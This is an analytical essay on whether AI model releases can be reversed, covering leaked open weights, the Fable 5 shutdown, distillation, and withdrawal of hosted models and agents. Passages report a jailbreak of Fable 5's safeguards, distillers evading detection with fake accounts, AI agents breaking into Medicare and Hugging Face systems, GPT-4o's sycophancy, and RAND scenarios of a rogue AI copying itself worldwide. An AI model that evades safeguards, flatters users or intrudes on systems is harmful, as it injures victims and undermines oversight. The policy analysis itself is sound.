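The objection about future generations changes the numbers most. If extinction also destroys everything later generations would have had, the loss from extinction becomes vastly larger, while the loss from waiting ten more years grows much less. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work allowed for very long delays on this view, provided they reduce the risk of extinction. McAleese's question then becomes the important one, because the main reason to hurry would be other dangers that could wipe people out in the meantime.

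Even if we accept Bostrom's argument, the 170,000 deaths a day count as a loss from delay only when the delayed system could have prevented them. About 5 million people die during a 30-day review, but nobody supposes that releasing GPT-5.6 a month earlier would have saved them. For current models, waiting causes more ordinary losses, such as software flaws that stay unpatched and research that takes longer. Some of these losses are also permanent, and most are easier to estimate.

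### What past delays taught

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early example of a developer delaying a model to learn more. When OpenAI announced the text-generating model in February, it published only the smallest of four versions because people might use the full model to produce spam or fake news. It published a version about three times larger in May, another in August, and the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, in November.

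OpenAI learned something in those nine months. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the full version's writing at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version published in August, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full version. OpenAI's software for detecting the full version's text was right about 95% of the time, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. The company also reported no strong evidence of misuse, but this was weaker reassurance than it sounds because the public hadn't yet had access to the full version.

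Each step was irreversible, because people could keep whatever OpenAI had published. But the smaller versions could presumably do less harm, so OpenAI was in effect running a pilot with a low L before taking the larger risk.

The delay also became less useful as it went on. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI could still learn from waiting, but after six months it could no longer keep such a model out of people's hands. A company that delays alone can protect the public only until someone else publishes something similar.

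OpenAI used the 27 days before it released Astra to strengthen the model's safeguards as well as test it. Being able to improve a model makes waiting more valuable than in the worked example, where testers can only find harmful models. If they could repair every harmful model in the same time, waiting would be worth 25 instead of 19, because the developer would gain 30 from each model it eventually released. A developer that expects to repair the model therefore has a reason to wait even when L is small.

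Waiting also fails when people learn quickly but can't act on what they learn. In Taiwan's consultation on Uber, drivers on both sides took three weeks to find that they agreed on points about tax, regulation and insurance, but the government took about three years to turn those points into rules. Officials and elected representatives first had to understand what the online agreement meant and then negotiate the details. Audrey Tang is wary of foreign accounts that mention only the three weeks. The government approved a programme for new kinds of taxi service in 2016, and Uber withdrew from Taiwan for a time. Three weeks may also have been too short to learn what most drivers wanted, because many had never heard of the consultation platform.

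A government that pauses a release for 30 days to test a model must already have the authority to act on the results when the tests begin. If it started drafting a law only after the testers found a problem, and worked at the pace of the Uber reforms, a law prompted by the weights Moonshot published in November 2026 would arrive in late 2029.

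## Whether released model weights can be recalled or contained

Supporters of the reversibility rule consider publishing weights their clearest case for delay, because nobody can recall the copies. A few companies have still tried to withdraw a model after its weights got out, and what happened to the copies gives a better idea of how permanent a release is.

### Attempts to take weights back

Meta announced the language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and meant to share it only with approved researchers. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that they had to request access and accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that copies soon spread as torrents, which downloaders share directly with one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's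 research page on GitHub.

In a copyright notice dated 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to act against the project llama-dl, which it accused of hosting the model or helping people download it. GitHub applied the notice to the project and 402 copies that other users had made, but this did not affect the torrents. In June two American senators complained to Meta that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The following month Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for public download.

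Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 on Monday 15 April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later, saying they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Android Authority found members of the model's Discord group sharing a list of mirrors. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* shows that a commercial service offered the model to customers almost as soon as Microsoft announced it and kept offering it after Microsoft withdrew it.

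Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, nearly two years after the model's release. Stanford researchers had found that the dataset behind the model contained links to images of child sexual abuse, and that the model was the most popular one for making explicit images. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway as calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody maintained. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) says its writers had been asking Hugging Face why it hosted the model, and that they thought their questions had prompted the removal.

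Hugging Face recorded more than 6 million downloads of the model in the month before its removal. One program can download the same file many times, so this isn't a count of people, but it shows that people still widely used a model from 2022. IEEE Spectrum reported that after the removal, the model was still on Civitai, another model-sharing site, along with hundreds of derivatives. Copies soon returned to Hugging Face. ZXC172 offers one there, *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, and describes the model as several generations out of date.

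In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the website Civitai announced that it would ban models built to reproduce the likeness of real people, which some users had used to make pornography without the subjects' consent. It gave uploaders a short grace period. Users organised an archive, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, a rival site. By 2025 people had published almost 35,000 such models, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Most were small modifications of a few published image generators. The developers of those generators never decided to release a tool for imitating a particular person, and they couldn't have withdrawn one.

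The most recent case is less well documented. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* reports that Microsoft took down an image model with 4 billion weights in July 2026, and that users responded by sharing mirrors and advising each other to make backups.

These companies could all delete their own pages, but none of them got the copies back. However, Microsoft and Runway seem to have done little beyond removing the official files, and no government has yet put real effort into hunting down a model. Deleting the official page may also deter some casual users, who may give up at an error message or distrust a stranger's copy, but how many is unknown.

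### Which controls remain after release

American law has mostly left published weights alone. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the bureau's reason, that the benefits of allowing publication "currently outweigh the risks". It adds that courts treat computer code as speech, so a government that tried to stop publication in advance would have to satisfy the strictest test under the First Amendment. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* gives a more practical reason for the exemption, that nobody can contain weights once they are public. In May 2025 the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule.

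The department had more success with hosted models. According to Khawam, it sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June 2026 saying that giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even within the United States, required a licence. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. If the same letter had gone to a company that had already published its weights, the company could only have closed its own service. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints".

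A chokepoint here is a company that many users depend on and that a government can identify and punish. For open models, the main chokepoints are the sites that store the model weights, the cloud providers that rent out computers to run the models, and the businesses that build products on them.

Storage sites are the easiest to deal with, as GitHub's response to Meta shows. But Meta could use copyright only because it had never given the public permission to copy LLaMA. A developer that publishes its weights under a permissive licence has given that permission, so a government wanting the files removed would need some other legal basis. Developers can also write licences that forbid harmful uses, but Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, from a 2024 workshop with GitHub, warns that these are hard to enforce. It divides fifteen protective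 measures among developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and application makers, and cautions that with so many parties involved, some responsibilities may go unmet.

Cloud providers matter more as models get larger. At one byte each, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill about three terabytes, nearly two hundred times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop, so most people who want to use the model will pay someone else to run it. A government could forbid companies in its territory to run it for customers. That would put the model out of reach of many small-time criminals, at least until smaller models became as good. Such a ban would have had little effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which runs on an ordinary gaming computer.

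Commercial users are the most likely to obey restrictions and, for most purposes, the least worrying. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected the US government to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not export to without a licence. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, lists sanctions and liability for hosting companies among the other measures under consideration. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* found one proposal puzzling because it would have used export controls to restrict American companies' imports.

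The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, raised cases that would complicate a ban on Chinese models. An American firm may run a Chinese model on its own servers without sending data elsewhere. An American start-up may have improved the model, and a European company may host the improved version. A ban would have to specify how much someone must change a model before it no longer counts as Chinese, and an inspector would have to establish where a given set of weights came from.

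Such controls would work reasonably well for keeping a foreign model out of banks and government offices. But the main reason to recall a dangerous model is to stop people from using it to make a virus or break into a hospital's computers. The controls are much weaker against these people, who are already prepared to break the law and need only the files and enough hardware.

A government can do more before a model's weights are published than after. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), Chinese officials are moving towards a system in which developers would publish basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Since the strongest open models now come from Chinese companies, a review in Beijing could have more effect than any American rule on what the rest of the world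 can download.

The June executive order made no distinction between open and hosted models, but Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that the American review now leaves out open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. The reversibility rule would instead give priority to reviewing open-weight models, since they are harder to recall than hosted ones.

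### How much time a delay can buy

Open models trail the best closed ones, so a government usually has some warning of what the public will soon be able to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI measured the gap in hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

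If that gap holds, people will be able to download a model as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra in about March or April 2027. OpenAI first suspected that Astra might be dangerous on 7 August 2026, so software companies that heard the warning then would have seven or eight months to find and fix their vulnerabilities. That is plenty of time to fix many software flaws but far too little to build defences against an engineered pandemic, and three months gives a government little time to do anything.

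A compulsory delay would lengthen the gap only once. If every developer had to hold its weights back for three months, open models would be nine or ten months behind in hacking instead of six or seven, and they would stay about that far behind. Companies like Hugging Face, which relied on an open model to investigate the attack on its servers, would also always be working with tools three months older than they could have had.

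Governments may also find it hard to keep the gap open. An article in Lawfare argues that three years of restrictions on selling advanced chips to China produced no lasting lead, and that the gap narrowed meanwhile. It also suggests that the restrictions may have helped Chinese developers catch up. The evidence for this second claim is thin, since nobody knows how fast they would have caught up without the restrictions.

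A single developer has less influence than a government, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. In July 2025, the company delayed another open model, gpt-oss, for extra safety tests. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks after gpt-oss came out, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

The earlier example can show how this affects the case for delay. It has a 20% chance of harm, a perfect test and a loss of 5 from waiting. Suppose a harmful model does damage of 10 a week and the delay lasts four weeks. This time, a rival will later publish an open model with the same dangers and uses, whatever the developer decides.

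| When the rival publishes | Average damage the delay prevents | Benefits lost by the delay |
|---|---|---|
| After 13 weeks | 26 | 5 |
| After 2 weeks | 4 | 2.5 |

Waiting is the better choice in both rows, but the choice matters much less with a quick rival. Waiting then prevents less damage, because the rival's model would cause the same harm from the third week on, and it loses fewer benefits, because users can switch to the rival's model. So if someone else will publish the model anyway, one company's choice makes little difference, but this doesn't make publishing right.

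The company may permanently lose customers who adopt the rival's model in the third week. The table omits this loss because the rival gains what the company loses. A developer may therefore publish first even though the public would be slightly better off if it waited. Every developer can reason the same way, and together they can cause a large permanent loss while each contributes very little. For weights, a rule that applies to all developers is therefore worth much more than one company's decision to wait.

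### Making a release safer in advance

Developers have also tried to limit in advance what a downloaded copy could ever do.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as its staff could make it, because it assumed someone outside the company would try the same. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the altered model was less capable in biology and hacking than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's High threshold. The altered model was slightly better at biology than existing open models, but OpenAI did not think the difference was large enough to matter. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have appeared since. Their appearance doesn't show that the test failed, because OpenAI had assumed it would happen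 and judged the model on that basis.

Petropoulos and colleagues object that the baseline for this test changes with every release, because OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the models already available. If each new open model is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one before it, the danger can double after fifteen releases, though no single release adds much. A fixed threshold, such as the High level in OpenAI's framework, avoids the problem as long as the company doesn't raise it.

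Filtering removes dangerous material from the data before a model learns from it. Moonshot says it did something like this with hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test, in which several models of 6.9 billion weights were trained from scratch, some of them without texts related to biological weapons. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They still knew little about the dangerous subject after further training on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text. This protection was more than ten times as durable as the best methods applied to a finished model.

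However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. The models were also small by current standards, and a larger one may be better at working out information left out of its training data. Partnership on AI adds that filtering very large datasets takes a lot of money and expertise, and that it is hard to remove everything harmful without making the data less varied. Filtering may work especially poorly for hacking, because the relevant knowledge is spread through ordinary writing about programming. Defenders also need that knowledge. The open model that Hugging Face used to study its attackers would have been of little help if it had known nothing about attacks.

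Another approach is to train the model so that a dangerous subject changes only a set part of it, which the developer can then leave out of the published version. This is the idea behind modular training, the research by Anthropic and AE Studio that Amodei mentioned in his reply to the open-weights letter. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a method of this kind by separating biology from the rest of what a small model learned from Wikipedia. The method handled wrongly labelled data better than filtering did. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as much training as it did after a common technique for making a finished model forget.

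If this works for large models, it would change how the reversibility rule applies to them. A developer could publish the general part, which nobody could recall but would do little harm, and offer the complete model only to approved biologists through its own servers, where it could revoke their access. A regulator could make two easier decisions instead of one hard one. But a sevenfold increase in training is more practical when the original amount is small, and a result from a small model trained on an encyclopedia is weak evidence about a model with three trillion weights.

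Methods for altering finished models have a poorer record. Petropoulos and colleagues note that researchers have criticised these methods for damaging useful abilities or being too easy to get round, but think it is too early to give up on them. For now, regulators would be wise to credit developers for filtering only after testers have tried to teach the model what was filtered out.

### What nobody can undo

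Copies of the weights are the only part of a release that cannot be undone at all. Meta, Microsoft, Runway and Civitai all failed to get copies back, and Microsoft's model had been available for only a few hours. Waiting for models to go out of date doesn't help much either, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still popular when it was nearly two years old.

A government can partly undo access to a released model by taking it away from companies that obey the law and from many people who can't afford the hardware to run it. This is more likely to work for a very large model than for a small one, and it becomes less likely to work as computers improve.

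How far the effects of released weights can be reversed depends on what people can do outside the model. Banks can refund victims of fraud and software companies can repair a flaw, regardless of who holds the weights. Nobody can do the same for a person whose likeness strangers have used for pornography, because the pictures spread the same way the models do.

Dependence is the least permanent of the four, and avoiding it is why some people prefer open weights. When a Hugging Face user, aki0327, tried to download Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2025 and got an error page, someone replied with the address of an identical copy. Businesses can still come to depend on a family of open models and the company that improves it. Lawfare reports that Chinese open models went from under 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61% of the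 traffic among its top models in 2026. The developers give the weights away and sell the products around them, which Sharma compares with Huawei's strategy in telecoms. Customers could leave, at some expense, and could keep running the old version while they moved.

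## Whether hosted models and autonomous agents can be withdrawn

Under the reversibility rule, a company may launch a hosted model without delay because it can switch the model off if something goes wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic had to switch off its best public model three days after launching it, and did so in one evening. It is much harder to undo what competitors have learned from a model, to repair what an agent has done on other people's computers, or to take a model away from people who have come to rely on it.

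### Switching off Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking.

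Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government heard about their report, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models on Friday 12 June, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic received the US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't single out foreign users, so it withdrew both affected models from everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes a script that sent one of them a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 pm. At 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes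 after the order arrived, Willison instead got an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8.

Switching the model off took less than a tenth of the three days between launch and withdrawal. Most of that time went on finding the flaw, reporting it and deciding what to do. The loss before withdrawal, L in the worked example, depends on the whole three days. Since a provider can already switch a model off quickly, it should reduce L by noticing problems sooner.

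Anthropic thinks the three days did little harm. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow flaw, and said that applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all launches. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. Because the government could lift the order later, it didn't need to settle the argument before acting.

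The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders had meanwhile signed a letter complaining that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. The Chinese company Zhipu AI launched its model GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as evidence that customers can't rely on American models. Zhipu's shares rose 33%. Lifting the order didn't bring back any customers who had moved to a competitor.

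Fable 5 was also different when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model now refused basic biology questions too.

Anthropic had still corrected the model for every user at once, which only a hosted provider can do. The correction made the model less useful, and customers had no choice about accepting it.

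### What competitors learn from the answers

Even if a provider keeps its weights private, a competitor can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. The new model can learn how the stronger one fixes a bug or plans a long task.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports their claim that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*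 (2026), the agencies believe that data from Fable 5 went into Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July.

If they are right, Moonshot worked quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, gives Kimi K3's release date as 16 July. By then the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days in June and fifteen in July. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, so within seven weeks of Fable 5's launch, some of Fable 5's abilities could have been in a file that neither Anthropic nor the US government could recall.

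It is hard to tell how much of Kimi K3's ability came from copying Fable 5. DW reported that the Chinese model rivalled Fable 5 on key benchmarks, but the government testers found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the most recent leading models. One possible reason is that Fable 5's classifiers blocked most hacking requests, which would have left Moonshot with few useful answers to copy. If so, the safeguards on a hosted model also limit what a competitor can learn from it. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into training Kimi K3 to hack.

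Providers try to catch distillers by looking for unusual use. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes how the companies allegedly avoided detection by creating fraudulent accounts, buying access through resellers that strip out identifying details, and switching automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. They also allegedly asked models to explain the reasoning behind their earlier answers, because providers normally hide that reasoning.

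Spreading the requests over more accounts makes them harder to notice. If a company wants five million answers in fifteen days, each of 1,000 accounts must ask about 333 questions a day, which should look suspicious. With 10,000 accounts, each asks about 33, no more than a busy programmer might.

The agencies suggested that providers could secretly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers with no way of knowing. If that customer were a hospital, the countermeasure might do more harm than the distillation.

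In April, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as companies get better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Stopping distillation may slow the next Chinese models, but Moonshot's existing models will keep whatever abilities they learned.

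China rejects the accusations. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson calls distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and says some American firms have disclosed distilling many Chinese models. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to its own technological strength. In an earlier statement translated by CSET, the Commerce Ministry complained that Washington ignored how soon Chinese models appear after American ones.

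That interval is weak evidence either way, because a company could release a model soon after an American one whether it had built the model independently or had collected answers since the day of the American launch. Reuters has some evidence that doesn't come from the US government. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations use American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

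The two governments disagree mainly about whether distillation is wrong and how much Chinese companies depend on it. Even if China is right that everyone does it, the reversibility rule has a problem, because several competitors will then copy some of the abilities of every popular hosted model. A regulator could still treat a public launch as reversible when the worry is an unpleasant persona. But if others could learn a dangerous ability from the model's answers, a launch to a short list of known customers, like that of Mythos 5, is much easier to reverse than a public one.

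### People and organisations that depend on a model

OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o, or a version of it, from ChatGPT three times. This seems to be the model Audrey Tang called 4.0.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. This is close to how supporters of the rule expect correction to work, because the company still had the old version and hardly anyone had had time to grow attached to the new one. But the rollback would not have restored the job of anyone the model had encouraged to resign in anger that weekend.

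The second withdrawal came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which people had been using for over a year. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers wanted the old model back. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work to a new model, and that some preferred the way GPT-4o talked.

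OpenAI announced the third withdrawal on 29 January 2026 and carried it out fifteen days later, on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI attributed this to improvements in its newer models. Such low use six months after the protest suggests that most people will give up a model if they have time and a good replacement. But 0.1% of every hundred million users is 100,000 people, probably including those most attached to the model, whom Tang was worried about.

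The retirement was also incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the models remain available through its API, so another company could still build a companion chatbot on GPT-4o. Business customers can turn on some older models for a limited period if their work relies on them, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. These exceptions make a withdrawal less painful, but if OpenAI were withdrawing a model because it was dangerous, they would leave it partly available.

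Businesses can depend on a model without having chosen it. After the June shutdown, Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that some companies' software automatically adopts the latest model. Such a company could have started relying on Fable 5 on the Tuesday and lost it on the Friday without anyone making a decision. The law firm also advised companies to check their contracts, testing procedures and industry regulations before moving work to a substitute. A bank, for example, might need weeks to approve Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic could offer it in an error message.

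The US government has tried to stop using Claude. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose" because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In early March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required the military to stop using the models and barred contractors from using them in government work (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

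Trump's announcement gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase the models out. Fable 5's ordinary users had less than five hours in June. Anthropic could have cut off the Pentagon's access in an evening, but even officials who regarded the company as a security risk thought the military needed half a year to replace Claude. If someone had found a dangerous fault in Claude during those six months, the armed forces would have had to choose between using a faulty model and losing it before they had a replacement.

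*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations on 26 June, four months after ordering agencies to stop using the company's products. This suggests that it is hard to give up the best model available, even for a customer with strong political reasons to do so. It doesn't prove that the phase-out had failed, because the two decisions had different purposes.

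### What agents leave on other people's computers

Someone other than an agent's developer often has to repair the harm the agent does. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

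Officials who know about a break-in can close the hole, change passwords and compare the records with a backup. They can't make an intruder forget a patient's file, but they can warn the patient. For about three months, the Australian government didn't know it had reason to do any of this. The effects turned out to be minor, but serious ones could have grown during the delay. In the worked example, a harmful model does 10 units of damage a week, so a three-month delay would bring L to about 130.

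When the developer learns of a break-in before the victim does, it has to report itself, and it has obvious reasons to delay. A short legal deadline for telling victims would therefore do more to make agents' mistakes reversible than a faster off switch.

The Hugging Face intrusion came to light sooner, and OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. Hugging Face still had to find out what the agents had done. It used Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 to go through more than 17,000 actions, according to The Next Web. A person spending one minute on each would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks. An agent can do more in a weekend than a security team can check in a month, so the victim needs its own AI to keep up.

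Tang is probably right that the intrusion was reversible for the files and passwords. Hugging Face would also need to be sure that the agents had left nothing behind, such as a hidden way back in, which is harder because no one can inspect everything. OpenAI could stop its own agents, but it could not restore someone else's servers.

### Agents that nobody controls

An agent could also copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't control. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, starts from an extreme case of this, in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens large numbers of people. The paper examines three things the United States might do at short notice without waiting for other countries.

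The first option is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys the electronics the AI runs on. Near its peak, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin small components. But a metal-sided building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and respond. The pulse would also damage the power grid and communications that people would need to fight the AI.

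Another option is to shut down the internet. The government could try to make the largest network companies stop passing on traffic, but many of them are outside the United States. It might have more success with the domain name system, the directory that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the system's 13 root servers. However, other computers keep copies of the directory that would last about a day, and a capable AI could use the numbers directly. Physically disconnecting the network would be harder still, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 submarine cables built or planned. Cutting the ten or twenty biggest exchange points and some groups of cables could stop most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

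Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and they would have to organise this without the internet.

Vermeer also considers fighting the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed, while hunter-killer programs would try to find and delete its copies. Both ideas are speculative, and people might lose control of these programs too. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing a crisis matters most.

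The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better wherever officials can identify the targets. Today, each copy of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need a rack of expensive servers, which officials could trace through its owner or electricity bill, so a few hundred phone calls to cloud companies might work better than any of Vermeer's options. That advantage will shrink as smaller models improve.

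Officials would first have to know that rogue agents were responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was behind it emerged as a key need. OpenAI's disclosure answered that question for Hugging Face, but a company that hadn't noticed its agents were missing couldn't have told anyone.

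The reversibility rule therefore puts giving agents the means to copy themselves to outside computers in the same category as publishing weights, even if the model is hosted and the company can close every customer's account. A company can often launch an agent without giving it this ability by limiting which computers the agent can reach.

### Measures that keep withdrawal possible

The easiest measure is to keep old models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Storing a model is cheap, since even the three terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro fit on a single large disk. Serving one to millions of people takes much more hardware, so restoring a stored model may take a while. OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back within a day in August 2025 because it had only just removed it.

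Reverting to an old model helps when its replacement turns out worse, but not when the old model is the harmful one, as GPT-4o was for users whose psychosis it deepened. The old model may also lack safeguards that the provider has developed since.

A provider can also make withdrawals more precise by identifying its users. Anthropic had to cut off everyone in June because it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. Mythos 5 had a short list of approved organisations, so the government could let some of them back five days before the public regained Fable 5. Checking every user's identity would make the next shutdown less disruptive, but millions of people would have to hand over documents to use a chatbot. That may be reasonable for the most dangerous functions, but it isn't for help with homework.

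Records help providers find out what needs repair. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so it can study attempts to get round the safeguards. That would have been long enough to investigate the Amazon researchers' method, which came to light within three days. But if a provider deleted such records after 30 days, a victim who learned of a break-in three months after it happened would be too late to ask for them. Keeping records longer would fix this, but it would also expose more private conversations if someone stole them.

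Before an agent edits a database, software can save a copy and restore it if the agent makes a mistake. This works very well for a single programmer's files but less well in a busy office, where restoring Monday's copy on Wednesday also deletes what people entered on Tuesday. When no one can restore the original state, the agent's owner can sometimes compensate for the mistake, for example by refunding a wrong charge.

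It often helps to have software hold an agent's emails or payments for a set time, so that a person can cancel them before they go out. Suppose an agent sends 200 emails an hour and the software holds each one for ten minutes. If someone notices a mistake after an hour, about 33 emails are still in the queue and 167 have gone. With a two-hour hold, the person could cancel all 200, but customers would wait two hours for every reply. The hold needs to last at least as long as people usually take to notice a mistake, so it suits payments and legal notices better than chat.

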